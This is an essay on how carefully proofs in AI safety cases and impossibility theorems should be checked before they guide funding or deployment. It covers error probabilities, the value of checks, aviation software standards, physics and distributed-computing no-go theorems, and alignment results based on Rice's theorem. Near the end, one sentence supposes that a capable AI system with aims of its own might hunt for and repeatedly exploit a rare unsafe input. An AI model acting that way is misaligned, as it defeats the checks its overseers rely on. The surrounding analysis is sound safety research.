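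Now take a safety case which claims that an AI system has a one in a million chance of a serious failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1% chance of failure if it is. (These inputs are illustrative, like all those in the calculations that follow. Nobody has measured them for alignment theorems.) Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the developer improved the system until the claimed figure was one in a billion, the answer would still be about 1 in 2,000, whereas halving the chance of an unsound argument would halve it.

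The result depends heavily on the two guesses. If the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and a 0.1% chance of failure if it is, the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 91,000. If the guesses are instead one in three and 10%, it is 1 in 30. Even the lowest of these figures is eleven times the one in a million claimed in the safety case.

A guarantee is often the special case in which P(X|A) is zero, but Ord and colleagues point out that P(X) can still be positive. The formula also works for impossibility results if X stands for "the approach succeeds". If there is a 5% chance that the theorem is unsound or doesn't apply, and a 20% chance that the approach succeeds in that case, the approach has a 1% chance of succeeding overall.

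Ord and colleagues think an error rate of one in a thousand is not unreasonable for a simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 50 such steps has about a 5% chance of containing at least one error. They discuss a safety analysis for RHIC, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, that needed around 30 steps. Even at one error per 10,000 steps, the analysis would have had a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far higher than its claimed yearly risk of less than two in a billion.

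That analysis did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw. When they repaired the argument, they got an even smaller upper bound on the risk, less than one in a trillion a year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) may be far below 1, but it is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

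*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever they can't avoid a choice. Some readers will object to making decisions with guesses like those above, but a reviewer who approves a system without further checks also relies on a probability, even if she never wrote it down.

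### What a check is worth

A check is worth buying if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a decisive error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss this would avert, and c is the cost of the check.

A *decisive* error is one that would change the decision. Many errors in proofs are not decisive, because the theorem is true anyway. According to a story in the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. For someone who relies only on the theorem, p should therefore exclude repairable errors in proofs but include misleading statements and false assumptions.

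With p = 5% and d = 70%, a check is worth 3.5% of whatever is at stake. That justifies spending up to £1,750 on checking when a £50,000 pilot grant is at stake, £175,000 when the risk is wrongly closing a £5m research programme, and £350m when a deployment puts £10bn at risk. A £10,000 check is worth buying once more than about £286,000 is at stake.

The table varies p and keeps d at 70%.

| Decision | Loss (L) | Worth of a check if p = 1% | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
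|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot grant | £50,000 | £350 | £1,750 | £7,000 |
| Closing a programme | £5m | £35,000 | £175,000 | £700,000 |
| Deployment | £10bn | £70m | £350m | £1.4bn |

In every column, the £10,000 check is too expensive for the pilot grant but well worth paying for in the other two decisions. This is still true if d is only 30%. These three decisions therefore don't require a precise estimate of p. An accurate estimate matters only when the two sides of the rule are close in value.

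In this rule, L is the average loss if nobody finds the error, and the worst case can be far larger. If a failure would do £10bn of damage but happens only 1% of the time when the guarantee is false, L is £100m and the check is worth £3.5m. The rule also assumes that finding the error averts the loss. If a company would deploy anyway, the check is worth nothing to it.

It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check wrongly flags 5% of sound theorems, and each false alarm costs £1m in delays. The expected cost is 95% × 5% × £1m = £47,500, which hardly matters next to £350m but is more than a quarter of the value of the check on the £5m programme.

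The rule still requires the value judgement Rudner described, since somebody has to put a number on L. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and choosing L is surely one of them.

### Why later reviews are worth less

The £350m is an upper limit on what to pay for one check. A sensible reviewer would spend far less, because each check is worth less than the one before.

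If 33 of 100 refereed papers have a serious flaw, a reviewer who catches 70% of flaws and raises no false alarms finds 23 of them and misses 10. The reviewer passes 77 papers, 10 of them flawed, so a clean review reduces the chance of a flaw from 33% to 13%. A second, independent reviewer catches 7 of those 10, which leaves 3 flawed papers among the 70 that pass both reviews, or 4%. A third would reduce the chance to about 1%. If each reviewer catches only half the flaws, the chance of a flaw is 20% after one clean review and 11% after two.

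So two good reviews bring an ordinary paper down to about the 5% used in the earlier calculations. If we apply the rule again after each clean review, no more reviews are worth £10,000 each for the pilot grant, but three more are for the programme and nine more for the deployment. The stakes are 2,000 times as high for the deployment as for the programme, but it needs only three times as many further reviews, at a total cost of £90,000.

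This also helps answer Pascal's mugging, the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed disaster seems to justify anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A reviewer can add that each independent check removes most of the remaining risk, so even enormous stakes justify only a modest number of checks.

Real reviewers are not independent. If the second reviewer misses 80% of the flaws that the first one missed, two clean reviews leave an 11% chance of a flaw, only slightly below the 13% after one. If one decisive error in ten is of a kind that every reader misses, the chance of error can't fall much below 0.5%, however many readers the company hires. With £10bn at stake, that leaves an expected loss of about £50m.

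The money should then go to a different kind of check or a different argument. Ord and colleagues praise a risk analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments. A flaw in one would not invalidate the other two. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If both arguments failed, such black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

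### Which check to buy

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes a story from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked a physicist what a calculation was and learned that it gave the probability that the test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming checked it himself and told the physicist the next day that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because no experiment could reach the necessary energies. The physicist replied that he had wanted him to check only the arithmetic.

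Hamming had done a proof check on an argument that needed an assumption audit. A funder can easily make the same mistake with an impossibility result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the proof is flawed and, independently, a 40% chance that the assumptions don't apply to the research she is considering. Of 1,000 such theorems, about 570 would have both a valid proof and assumptions that apply, so the chance of error is 43%.

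A perfect proof check would reject 50 of the 1,000. Of the 950 that pass, 570 are sound, so the chance of error is still 40%. An assumption audit that catches 70% of inapplicable assumptions would reject 280. Of the 720 that pass, 570 are sound, so the chance of error is 21%. An audit that caught only one in eight of the inapplicable assumptions would reduce the chance of error as much as the perfect proof check.

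These figures depend on the assumptions being the weak point. If the chance of a bad proof were 33%, the total chance of error would be 60%. A perfect proof check would reduce it to 40%, slightly better than the 44% achieved by the audit, but a more realistic check that caught 70% of bad proofs would reduce it only to 48%. If the chance of a bad proof were 33% and the chance of inapplicable assumptions were only 5%, the audit would be nearly useless.

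It is therefore worth spending an hour guessing where the error is likely to be before spending £10,000 looking for it. Even when the error is more likely to be in the assumptions, it is tempting to buy a proof check, because mathematicians know how to do one and it ends with a clear answer, while an assumption audit usually ends in an argument about the real system.

Ord and colleagues similarly distinguish between an argument's theory, its model and its calculations, and they give an example of a model that failed even though very careful people built it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Rechecking their model's arithmetic would have confirmed the wrong prediction.

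### How errors come to light

The size of L also depends on how long an error survives, which differs a great deal between the three uses.

People usually discover that a guarantee is false when it causes a loss, which is too late if the first loss is a catastrophe. They tend to discover that an exploratory result is false when someone can't extend the theorem or get it to work in an experiment. Researchers may waste some months before then.

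People may never discover that an impossibility result is false, because those who believe it don't try to build what it rules out. The funder could even count the money she saves each year as a benefit of the theorem.

Suppose the programme would have produced £250,000 of value a year. If research on the question continues and has a 50% chance each year of exposing the error, the error lasts two years on average and costs £500,000. If everyone has stopped and the chance is 5% a year, it lasts 20 years on average and costs £5m. With p and d as before, checking the theorem before closing the programme is worth £17,500 in the first case and £175,000 in the second. The check is worth more in the second case only because nobody else is working on the question and might find the mistake.

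The chance that an error would surface each year also affects how much a theorem's age should reassure us. If a theorem again starts with a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would have a 50% chance of surfacing each year, five years with no error found reduce the chance that it is wrong to 0.2%. If an error would have a 5% chance of surfacing each year, the same five years reduce it only to 3.9%. XCB's flawed proof stood for seventeen years, which suggests that guarantees against rare events or undetected attackers may be closer to the second case. If an impossibility result ended all work on a problem, the yearly chance could be even lower. Lists of known errors probably also include too few false impossibility results, so finding few there is weak evidence that they are rare.

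### How aviation scales its scrutiny

The aviation industry already examines software more closely when its failure would be more serious. DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011, assigns aircraft software to levels, with A the strictest and D among the least strict. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this standard as a way to show compliance with the agency's rules. The minimum level depends on how severe the consequences of a function's failure would be, and a developer who follows the standard has to meet every objective for that level.

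A developer who wants to reuse software approved for one use in another has to compare the level it met with the level the new use requires. Software that met Level 2 of an earlier version of the standard can be used at levels B, C and D, but the developer has to upgrade it for level A. The FAA also expects developers to look for safety problems in the software's earlier installations. Under the same policy for theorems, an exploratory result could stay lightly checked until somebody wanted to use it in a safety case.

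A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use to write and check software. It has five qualification levels, and LDRA, which sells testing tools, publishes a table of when each one applies. A tool that produces part of the aircraft's software could insert an error, so for level A software it must meet the strictest level. A tool that only looks for errors can at worst miss one, so it normally has to meet only the least strict level. But if the developer uses that tool's results to justify dropping another check, the tool must meet a stricter level when the software is at level A or B. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several filters to catch errors, and that using a tool this way removes one of them.

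If a reviewer has a proof of a guarantee and still runs all her tests, an error in the proof may only reduce her confidence. If she cancels the tests because of the proof, the same error could let a dangerous system through. Reviewers reading a safety case should ask which tests the developer would have run without the theorem, since those tests are part of what the proof has replaced.

### Should every theorem meet the same standard?

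The best reason to hold all theorems to one standard is that their uses change. A researcher may publish a result to suggest a project, and someone may later cite it in a safety case without asking how carefully anyone checked it. The author can't predict who will do this. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* argues that the argument from inductive risk does not apply to scientists' public communication, and publishing a theorem is public communication in this sense. A uniform standard would also remove the temptation to call a result exploratory to avoid scrutiny.

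The calculations support this argument more strongly than one might expect. A £10,000 check is worth only £1,750 for the pilot grant. But it is still worth buying early if there is more than a 4.7% chance that the result will later help to close a £5m programme without anyone rechecking it. If the result could instead help to justify a £10bn deployment without being checked, a chance of about 1 in 42,000 is enough.

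However, most theorems will never be used for anything so important, and it is cheaper to wait and check those that are. Checking 1,000 exploratory results would cost £10m. If ten of them later reached a safety case, checking those ten on arrival would cost £100,000. Jeffrey's objection also applies, because a standard strict enough for the ten is too strict for the other 990. But waiting works only if reviewers notice every change of use. If one of the ten had a 10% chance of being used unchecked in a £10bn deployment, an early check would avert an expected loss of £35m, which is more than the cost of checking all 1,000.

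Machine checking may soon settle part of this dispute. AI has already cut the time for some Lean proofs from months to days. Once a proof check costs less than £1,750, including the time a person spends comparing the formal statement with the intended one, it is worth the money even on the pilot grant, provided that the 5% and the 70% refer to errors this kind of check can find. A uniform standard for proofs would then be sensible.

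A uniform standard for checking assumptions would not be practical, however easy Lean becomes to use. Whether the agent has a company credit card depends on the company, so a mathematician who proves a theorem about payment gates can't check that assumption for a company that hasn't bought the agent yet.

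## When an impossibility theorem should stop a line of research

Before stopping a project because of an impossibility theorem, a funder needs to know whether the team can work outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem about daily payment totals is clearly stated and its proof is sound, but a team that can get the payees' names has no reason to stop work. A team designing a perpetual motion machine should stop, because it has no such way around the impossibility result.

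### The parts of a no-go theorem

Dardashti divides a no-go theorem in physics into five parts: a goal, physical assumptions, background assumptions, a framework and a mathematical structure. Working within the framework, physicists express the physical assumptions in the mathematical structure and derive a result that contradicts the goal or the background assumptions. The mathematical structure includes the tools used in the derivation, such as approximations.

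His main example comes from the 1960s, when particle physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time; for example, an experiment gives the same result if you move the whole laboratory a mile. Internal symmetries concern other properties of particles; for example, the strong nuclear force treats protons and neutrons alike. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated assumptions, that the two kinds can exist side by side but can't mix, and most physicists stopped trying to mix them.

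Between 1971 and 1974 three groups mixed them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, the usual mathematical description of continuous symmetries. The three groups used graded Lie algebras, a more general structure in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s. The assumption that failed was therefore not one of the five on the list. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it.

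The weak part can also be a physical assumption, the framework or the goal. Coleman and Mandula assumed that the scattering of particles varies smoothly with energy, and defended this by remarking that most physicists believed it. That assumption has far less support than energy conservation. Their framework described only what goes into and comes out of a collision, and it isn't obvious that the result carries over to other formulations. The goal can also be vague. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2016) discusses theorems against explaining quantum statistics in classical terms. Some of them are striking if the goal is a theory of the world, but have no force if the goal is to build a classical system that produces the same statistics.

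Dardashti concludes that physicists have often drawn the wrong lesson from no-go theorems. They tend to give up the goal because it is the one part that accepted physics doesn't already contain, but the theorem gives no reason to reject the goal rather than another part. He thinks no-go theorems are unreliable tools for stopping research programmes and are "(at first)" best understood as "go theorems", which point out directions to explore.

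His historical evidence is weaker than his logic. He lists several theorems that physicists got around but doesn't count the ones that held, so we can't tell how often a way around exists. Much also depends on the words "at first". He says an impossibility becomes more convincing as people explore the alternatives and fail, but he doesn't say how much failure is enough.

### Perpetual motion and other good reasons to stop

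An impossibility result should sometimes stop a funder from supporting a line of research. Each inventor of a perpetual motion machine has a new arrangement of weights or magnets, but a funder can reject them all because they violate the conservation of energy. If 100 inventors each ask for £50,000, she saves £5m and the time it would take to find the flaw in each design.

An impossibility theorem can stop the search for a perpetual motion machine because none of the usual ways around such a theorem is available. Every engine anyone has tested supports the assumption that energy is conserved. The theorem covers all machines, so there is no other class to try. Relaxing the goal doesn't help either, since a machine that gives out slightly less energy than it takes in is just an ordinary machine.

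A theorem can also save effort without ending work on the goal. Lipton and Regan (2013), in a blog post on no-go theorems, give an example from the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Suppose every computer had access to an "oracle" that instantly answers some extra kind of question. Baker, Gill and Solovay proved that the answer to P versus NP is yes with one oracle and no with another. An argument that works with any oracle therefore can't settle the problem, and a reader can reject such an argument without finding the specific error. But P versus NP is still open, and other kinds of argument might settle it.

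Sometimes a tiny change in the assumptions is enough to avoid an impossibility result. Lipton and Regan also mention dividing any angle into three equal parts, which is impossible with a straightedge and compass but becomes possible if a single distance is marked on the straightedge.

### Von Neumann's theorem against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. In 1932 von Neumann asked whether this could be because physicists don't know the values of some hidden variables, just as they don't know the position of every molecule in a gas. If so, they should in principle be able to sort any collection of particles into groups in which every measurement has a fixed result. He called such groups *dispersion-free*.

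Write Exp(R) for the average result of measuring a quantity R on a large group of particles. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out four assumptions behind the theorem:

1. Every quantity has an average, which doesn't depend on how you measure it.
2. Averages add, so Exp(aR + bS) = a Exp(R) + b Exp(S), even if nobody can measure R and S together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator (in simple cases a matrix), and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
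4. The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann derived the formula Exp(R) = Tr(UR) from these. U is an operator that describes the group, the R on the right is the operator for the quantity, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The spin of an electron shows why this formula rules out dispersion-free groups. Physicists can measure spin along any direction, and the result is always "up", scored as 1, or "down", scored as 0. In a dispersion-free group, the result for each direction is fixed, so the average must be 0 or 1. According to the formula, the average changes gradually as the direction of measurement turns, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 and must be the same in every direction. But turning the direction by 180° swaps up and down, so the average would also have to change, which is a contradiction.

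The weak point is the second assumption. Spin can instead be scored as +1 or −1. Let X and Y be the spin along two perpendicular directions, which nobody can measure at the same time. The sum of their operators corresponds to a measurement along the diagonal between those directions, scaled so that the result is +√2 or −√2. Bub (2010, *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*) uses these numbers to explain Bell's criticism. In a dispersion-free group each average equals the fixed value, so the second assumption requires +√2 or −√2 to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, but such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2.

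The averages over a larger group can still add up. Suppose each electron carries a hidden number h, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and

X is always +1

Y is +1 if h < 0.5, and −1 otherwise

the diagonal measurement gives +√2 if h < 0.854, and −√2 otherwise

The three averages are 1, 0 and 1, as quantum mechanics predicts for electrons with spin up along the first direction. The hidden number fixes every result in advance, and the averages add even though the individual values don't. In 1966 Bell published a model of this kind that covered spin in all directions. He argued that additivity is a peculiar feature of quantum averages, and that hidden variables need to reproduce it only when averaged over.

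### The objections before Bell

Grete Hermann had made essentially the same point in a 1935 essay, which Mermin and Schack quote. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She agreed that averages add for any group that quantum mechanics can describe, but this doesn't show that they add for smaller groups picked out using a new property. Assuming that they do means assuming that no such property affects the results, which is what von Neumann had to prove.

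Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, describes what happened to Hermann's objection. She first made it in a 1933 manuscript that Bohr, Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker read. Von Weizsäcker conceded that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory. Hermann's essay then appeared in a little-known philosophy series, and her summary for physicists left von Neumann out. She had also concluded that nobody needed to look for hidden variables, so her readers had little reason to try.

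Louis de Broglie had proposed a counterexample by 1927, five years before von Neumann's book. It was a hidden-variable theory, and he dropped it after other physicists objected. David Bohm rediscovered the idea and published a full version in 1952. According to *Forewords for the special issue 'Pilot-wave and beyond'* (2022), Bohm had previously written a textbook containing a supposed proof that hidden variables were impossible.

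In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. The theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Bub uses Bohm's example of a particle in a sealed box to explain how the theory avoids von Neumann's theorem. The particle is at rest, but anyone who measures its momentum finds it moving, because the measurement changes the wave and the wave sets the particle in motion. The particle did not have the measured momentum beforehand, so measured values need not add up as von Neumann required.

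Dieks quotes Bohm's 1952 paper as arguing that von Neumann had considered only an "excessively narrow" class of hidden variables, and reports that Pauli also understood this. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022) therefore seems to go too far in stating that nobody could explain how Bohm's theory and von Neumann's proof could both stand until Bell examined the assumptions.

Historians also disagree about how much the theorem delayed research. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) claims that von Neumann's book strongly discouraged discussion of hidden variables for decades, whereas Dieks thinks that leading physicists knew the theorem's limits. But Dieks also reports that de Broglie admitted in 1953 to having overrated it. Bell couldn't read the German proof, and according to *The Depth and Breadth of John Bell's Physics*, he was inclined for a while to believe Max Born's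 account of it. De Broglie and Bell were two of the people most likely to work on hidden variables, so the theorem probably did delay some research.

### Did Bell misread von Neumann?

Bub and Dieks think so, arguing that the second assumption is only a definition and so can't be false. If nobody can measure R and S together, "R + S" has no obvious meaning, so von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average is the sum of the averages of R and S. On this reading, he proved that hidden variables are incompatible with representing physical quantities by operators in the usual way. Dieks adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every hidden-variable theory, and wrote only that such a theory would require changing quantum mechanics in essential respects.

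Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption already defines R + S as the quantity that belongs to the sum of the operators. The second assumption is then a real claim, which can be false for the smaller groups without affecting the rest of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann blamed the assumptions about operators and concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false". Mermin and Schack think he overlooked the easier option of rejecting the second assumption for the smaller groups.

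For a single spin, the model with the hidden number h supports Mermin and Schack, since it keeps the operators and gives up only additivity. But most systems are more complicated, and for them giving up additivity is not enough. Mermin and Schack note that Gleason later derived the same formula for systems with at least three dimensions, without assuming additivity for quantities that nobody can measure together. Theories like Bohm's survive because a measurement's result can depend on how someone carries it out, a possibility that *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* says Gleason's proof also neglects. So von Neumann's conclusion was closer to the truth than Bell suggested when he called the proof "silly".

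Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, also defend von Neumann. They blame some of the confusion on the mistranslation of *prüfen* ("examine") as "prove". But they admit that Hermann probably read the German, and she objected anyway.

A funder doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the theorem doesn't rule out Bohm's theory. But she does have to read past the summary. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) repeats the story that von Neumann made an obvious error and attributes that story to Dieks, using the opening lines of his abstract. In those lines, Dieks is describing a story that he goes on to reject.

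Finding the weak assumption also led to better physics. Bohm's theory is nonlocal, meaning that distant particles can affect one another instantly, and Bell asked whether every hidden-variable theory had to be nonlocal. He proved that local ones must obey an inequality that quantum mechanics violates, and decades of experiments have confirmed the violation. *Quantum Analytical Mechanics* (2025) criticizes the Nobel committee that honoured those experiments in 2022 for describing the inequality as if it applied to all hidden variables. The criticism is fair, although the paper promotes a hidden-variable theory of its own.

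### The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem

In 1983 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that when computers have to agree on a yes or a no by sending messages, and one of them may crash, no method can guarantee that the working computers will always reach a decision. The theorem assumes that the computers make no random choices, and that every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time.

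The proof relies on the fact that nobody can tell a crashed computer from a slow one. If all the computers start with the same vote, "yes" or "no", they must decide on that vote. Suppose the starting votes always determined the decision. If the votes were changed from all "no" to all "yes" one at a time, at some point a single computer's vote would change the decision. But that computer could crash before sending anything, and the others would then have to reach the same decision whichever way it had voted. So for at least one set of starting votes, the decision depends on the order in which messages arrive. From any such undecided position, delaying the right messages leads to another undecided position, so the computers can go on forever without deciding.

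Later proofs have confirmed this theorem. *Time is not a Healer, but it Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023) lists several, including one with a machine-checked version in Isabelle/HOL, a system similar to Lean. Constable's *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever* (2011) proves a version that shows how to construct the endless run. In principle, if a proposed method were claimed to break the theorem, a funder could use Constable's proof to construct an endless run for that method.

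Research on agreement continued. In the same year, Michael Ben-Or published a randomised method that has computers toss coins when they are stuck. In a simplified version with three computers, all the coins match in one round out of four on average, so the chance of still being stuck after 20 rounds is about 0.3%. Lynch herself worked on other ways round the theorem. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of her work, lists a 1986 paper on approximate agreement and a 1988 paper on partial synchrony. In approximate agreement, the computers only have to settle on numbers that are close together. Partial synchrony means message delays have a limit, but the computers may not know what it is or when it will start to apply.

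This theorem redirected research, while von Neumann's seems to have discouraged it. One likely reason is that an engineer could obviously change the assumptions "deterministic" and "no limit on delays", whereas additivity looked like a harmless mathematical assumption. The goals also differed, since people who run networks of computers need the computers to agree, but physicists could predict their experiments perfectly well without hidden variables.

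### A procedure for finding ways round

The first step is to write the theorem as a list of assumptions, together with the class of methods and the goal. This means going through the proof and noting what each step relies on, including anything too familiar for the author to mention. A reader from a neighbouring field can help, since a specialist in 1967 would hardly have thought to write down "symmetries form a Lie algebra". Theorems about undecidability and alignment need the same treatment.

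Next, ask what you could do if each item on the list were false or different, and what it would cost. For the Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem, the answers look like this:

| Item on the list | What changing it permits | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Computers never toss coins | Randomised agreement | No fixed time by which they must decide |
| Message delays have no limit | Methods for partial synchrony | No guaranteed decision until the limit applies |
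| Everyone must agree exactly | Approximate agreement | No use for a yes-or-no decision |
| A computer may crash | Waiting for every vote and counting them | One crash stops everything |

The next step is to look for an existing method that does what the theorem seems to forbid. If it works, at least one assumption on the list must be false for that method, even if nobody can yet say which. Anyone applying this test to von Neumann's theorem in 1932 could have started with de Broglie's theory. The search should include old and unfashionable work, and mathematics from other fields.

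The final choice is between stopping, relaxing the goal and changing the class of methods. The monitoring team should change the class of methods if the company will hand over the payees' names, and relax the goal if privacy law prevents that. If the team can only ever get the totals, and they reveal fraud no better than chance, the funder should turn the project down.

### What would justify stopping outright

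An impossibility theorem should stop a line of research only if it covers what the team proposes to do. The more harm that wrongly stopping would do, the more checking the proof needs. Each assumption should either have strong evidence behind it or be one the team couldn't change without losing more than it gained. People who wanted a way around the theorem should also have looked for one and failed.

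Even then a funder can't be certain. In 1965, before Coleman and Mandula, Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh sorted all the ways of combining the two kinds of symmetry into four cases. He showed that one case was trivial and argued that the other three were physically unreasonable. His classification was complete for Lie algebras of finite order, but supersymmetry doesn't use an ordinary Lie algebra. Dardashti points out that nobody can check every possible mathematical structure.

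But she doesn't need certainty to turn down a grant. Suppose a programme costs £500,000 and would produce £5m of value if there is a way round the theorem, and after following the procedure she thinks there is a 2% chance of one. The programme's expected value is £100,000, which is less than its cost, so she shouldn't fund it. A further search costing £20,000 would still be worth funding if it had a 50% chance of finding a way round that exists. The search would be worth 2% × 50% × £4.5m = £45,000, where £4.5m is the programme's value minus its cost. For perpetual motion, the chance is so small that even the search isn't worth funding.

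She should also stop only the work that the theorem rules out. The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem is a good reason to reject a deterministic method that is claimed to guarantee a decision however late messages arrive, but it would not have justified closing a programme on agreement between computers.

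## Checking impossibility results about AI alignment

Impossibility results about AI alignment repeatedly draw on Rice's theorem and complexity theory. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is about questions that no program can answer however long it runs. Complexity theory deals with questions that a program can answer, but perhaps not in a useful amount of time. A funder who understands both can often find the weak assumption in an alignment paper without following every line of the proof.

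### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a program, the tester, existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If the tester outputs "it stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the tester outputs "it runs forever", the contrary program stops. The tester's output is therefore wrong when the contrary program is given its own text, so no such tester can exist.

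Safety checks run into the same problem. Suppose a company wants a checker that reads the program of any purchasing agent and decides whether the agent would ever pay out more than £100. Take any program T and input I, where T makes no payments itself, and write this agent:

run T on I

pay £200

The agent breaks the limit if T halts on input I, and never pays anything if T runs forever. A checker that was right about every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

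Rice showed that the same is true of every *non-trivial* property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof barely changes. Some program S must differ in this property from a program that runs forever and does nothing, so the second line becomes "behave like S". The result is limited to behaviour because some properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, are easy to check.

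The theorem has the form

for every checker M, there is a program S that M gets wrong

For any one program, either a checker that always answers "safe" or a checker that always answers "unsafe" is right, so it is a mistake to remember the theorem as "there is a program that every checker gets wrong". The theorem also covers only checkers that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. A checker that may reply "don't know" can be right whenever it gives one of the other two answers. A company that deployed only the agents such a checker marked "safe" would never run an unsafe agent, though it would reject some safe ones.

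### Questions that take too long

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. A program with n bits of memory and no new input can be in only 2^n different states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle of states forever. With 10 bits, anyone can find out whether the program stops by watching it for 1,024 steps. With 300 bits, the same method still works in principle, but it could take about 2 × 10^90 steps, which is longer than anyone could wait.

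Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows like a power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, rather than like 2^n. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which the right evidence lets you quickly confirm a "yes", and coNP is the class for which it lets you quickly confirm a "no". "Is this agent safe on every input?" is in coNP if the agent runs quickly, since one bad input is enough to show that it isn't safe. A question is *NP-hard* if every question in NP translates quickly into it, and *coNP-complete* if it is in coNP and every question in coNP translates quickly into it. A fast method for any NP-hard or coNP-complete question would give a fast method for every question in NP and coNP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

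Deciding whether a formula with m true-or-false variables is true for all 2^m combinations of their values is coNP-complete. Suppose an agent receives m yes-or-no facts about an order, and pays the correct price if they make the formula true and £200 if they make it false. The agent is safe on every order exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast checker for agents would also be a fast checker for formulas.

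Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2025 result by Yao that checking a sufficiently expressive system against a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. In a proof by the translation above, the requirement has to be strict enough to rule out even one failure in 2^m inputs. The agent fails at that rate if the formula is false for just one combination, and the checker has to distinguish that rate from zero. The proof doesn't apply if a reviewer tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 2^m or more.

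Suppose she tolerates one failure in a billion. The proof then applies only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can try every combination of 29 yes-or-no facts, since there are only about 537 million. If m is larger, she can test a random sample. About three billion random orders without a failure would give her 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. It can still be very hard to decide exactly whether a rate is above or below one in a billion, but she doesn't need to know that. For any fixed tolerance above zero, this proof soon stops applying as systems grow.

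A defender of the theorem can reply that the average rate is irrelevant if somebody is looking for the bad input. A fraudster who finds the one order in a billion that makes the agent pay £200 will send it repeatedly, and a capable AI system with aims of its own might do something similar. Then only a rate of zero is good enough, and the hardness result applies in full. But the result is about the worst case. Some agents have a hard formula hidden in them, but many don't, and a company can choose which to build.

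### Arguments that safe systems are too rare to find

Some impossibility arguments claim that safe systems are so rare that training will never reach one. In the strongest version, the safe settings of a network's parameters have *measure zero*, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe.

A system with one parameter is a useful test of a claim that safe settings have measure zero. Suppose an agent pays £w for every order, where w is between 0 and 200, and counts as safe if w is at most 100. Half of the settings are safe. If the agent is safe at 50, it is also safe at 49 and 51, because a small change in the parameter makes a small change in the payment. The safe settings have measure zero only if safety requires an exact value, such as 37.

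Even then, training could find it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes w in whatever direction reduces the error. If the error is the squared distance from 37, gradient descent with the right step size reaches 37 in one step from any starting point. Anyone who argues that training almost always misses such a small target is assuming that training doesn't move w toward it.

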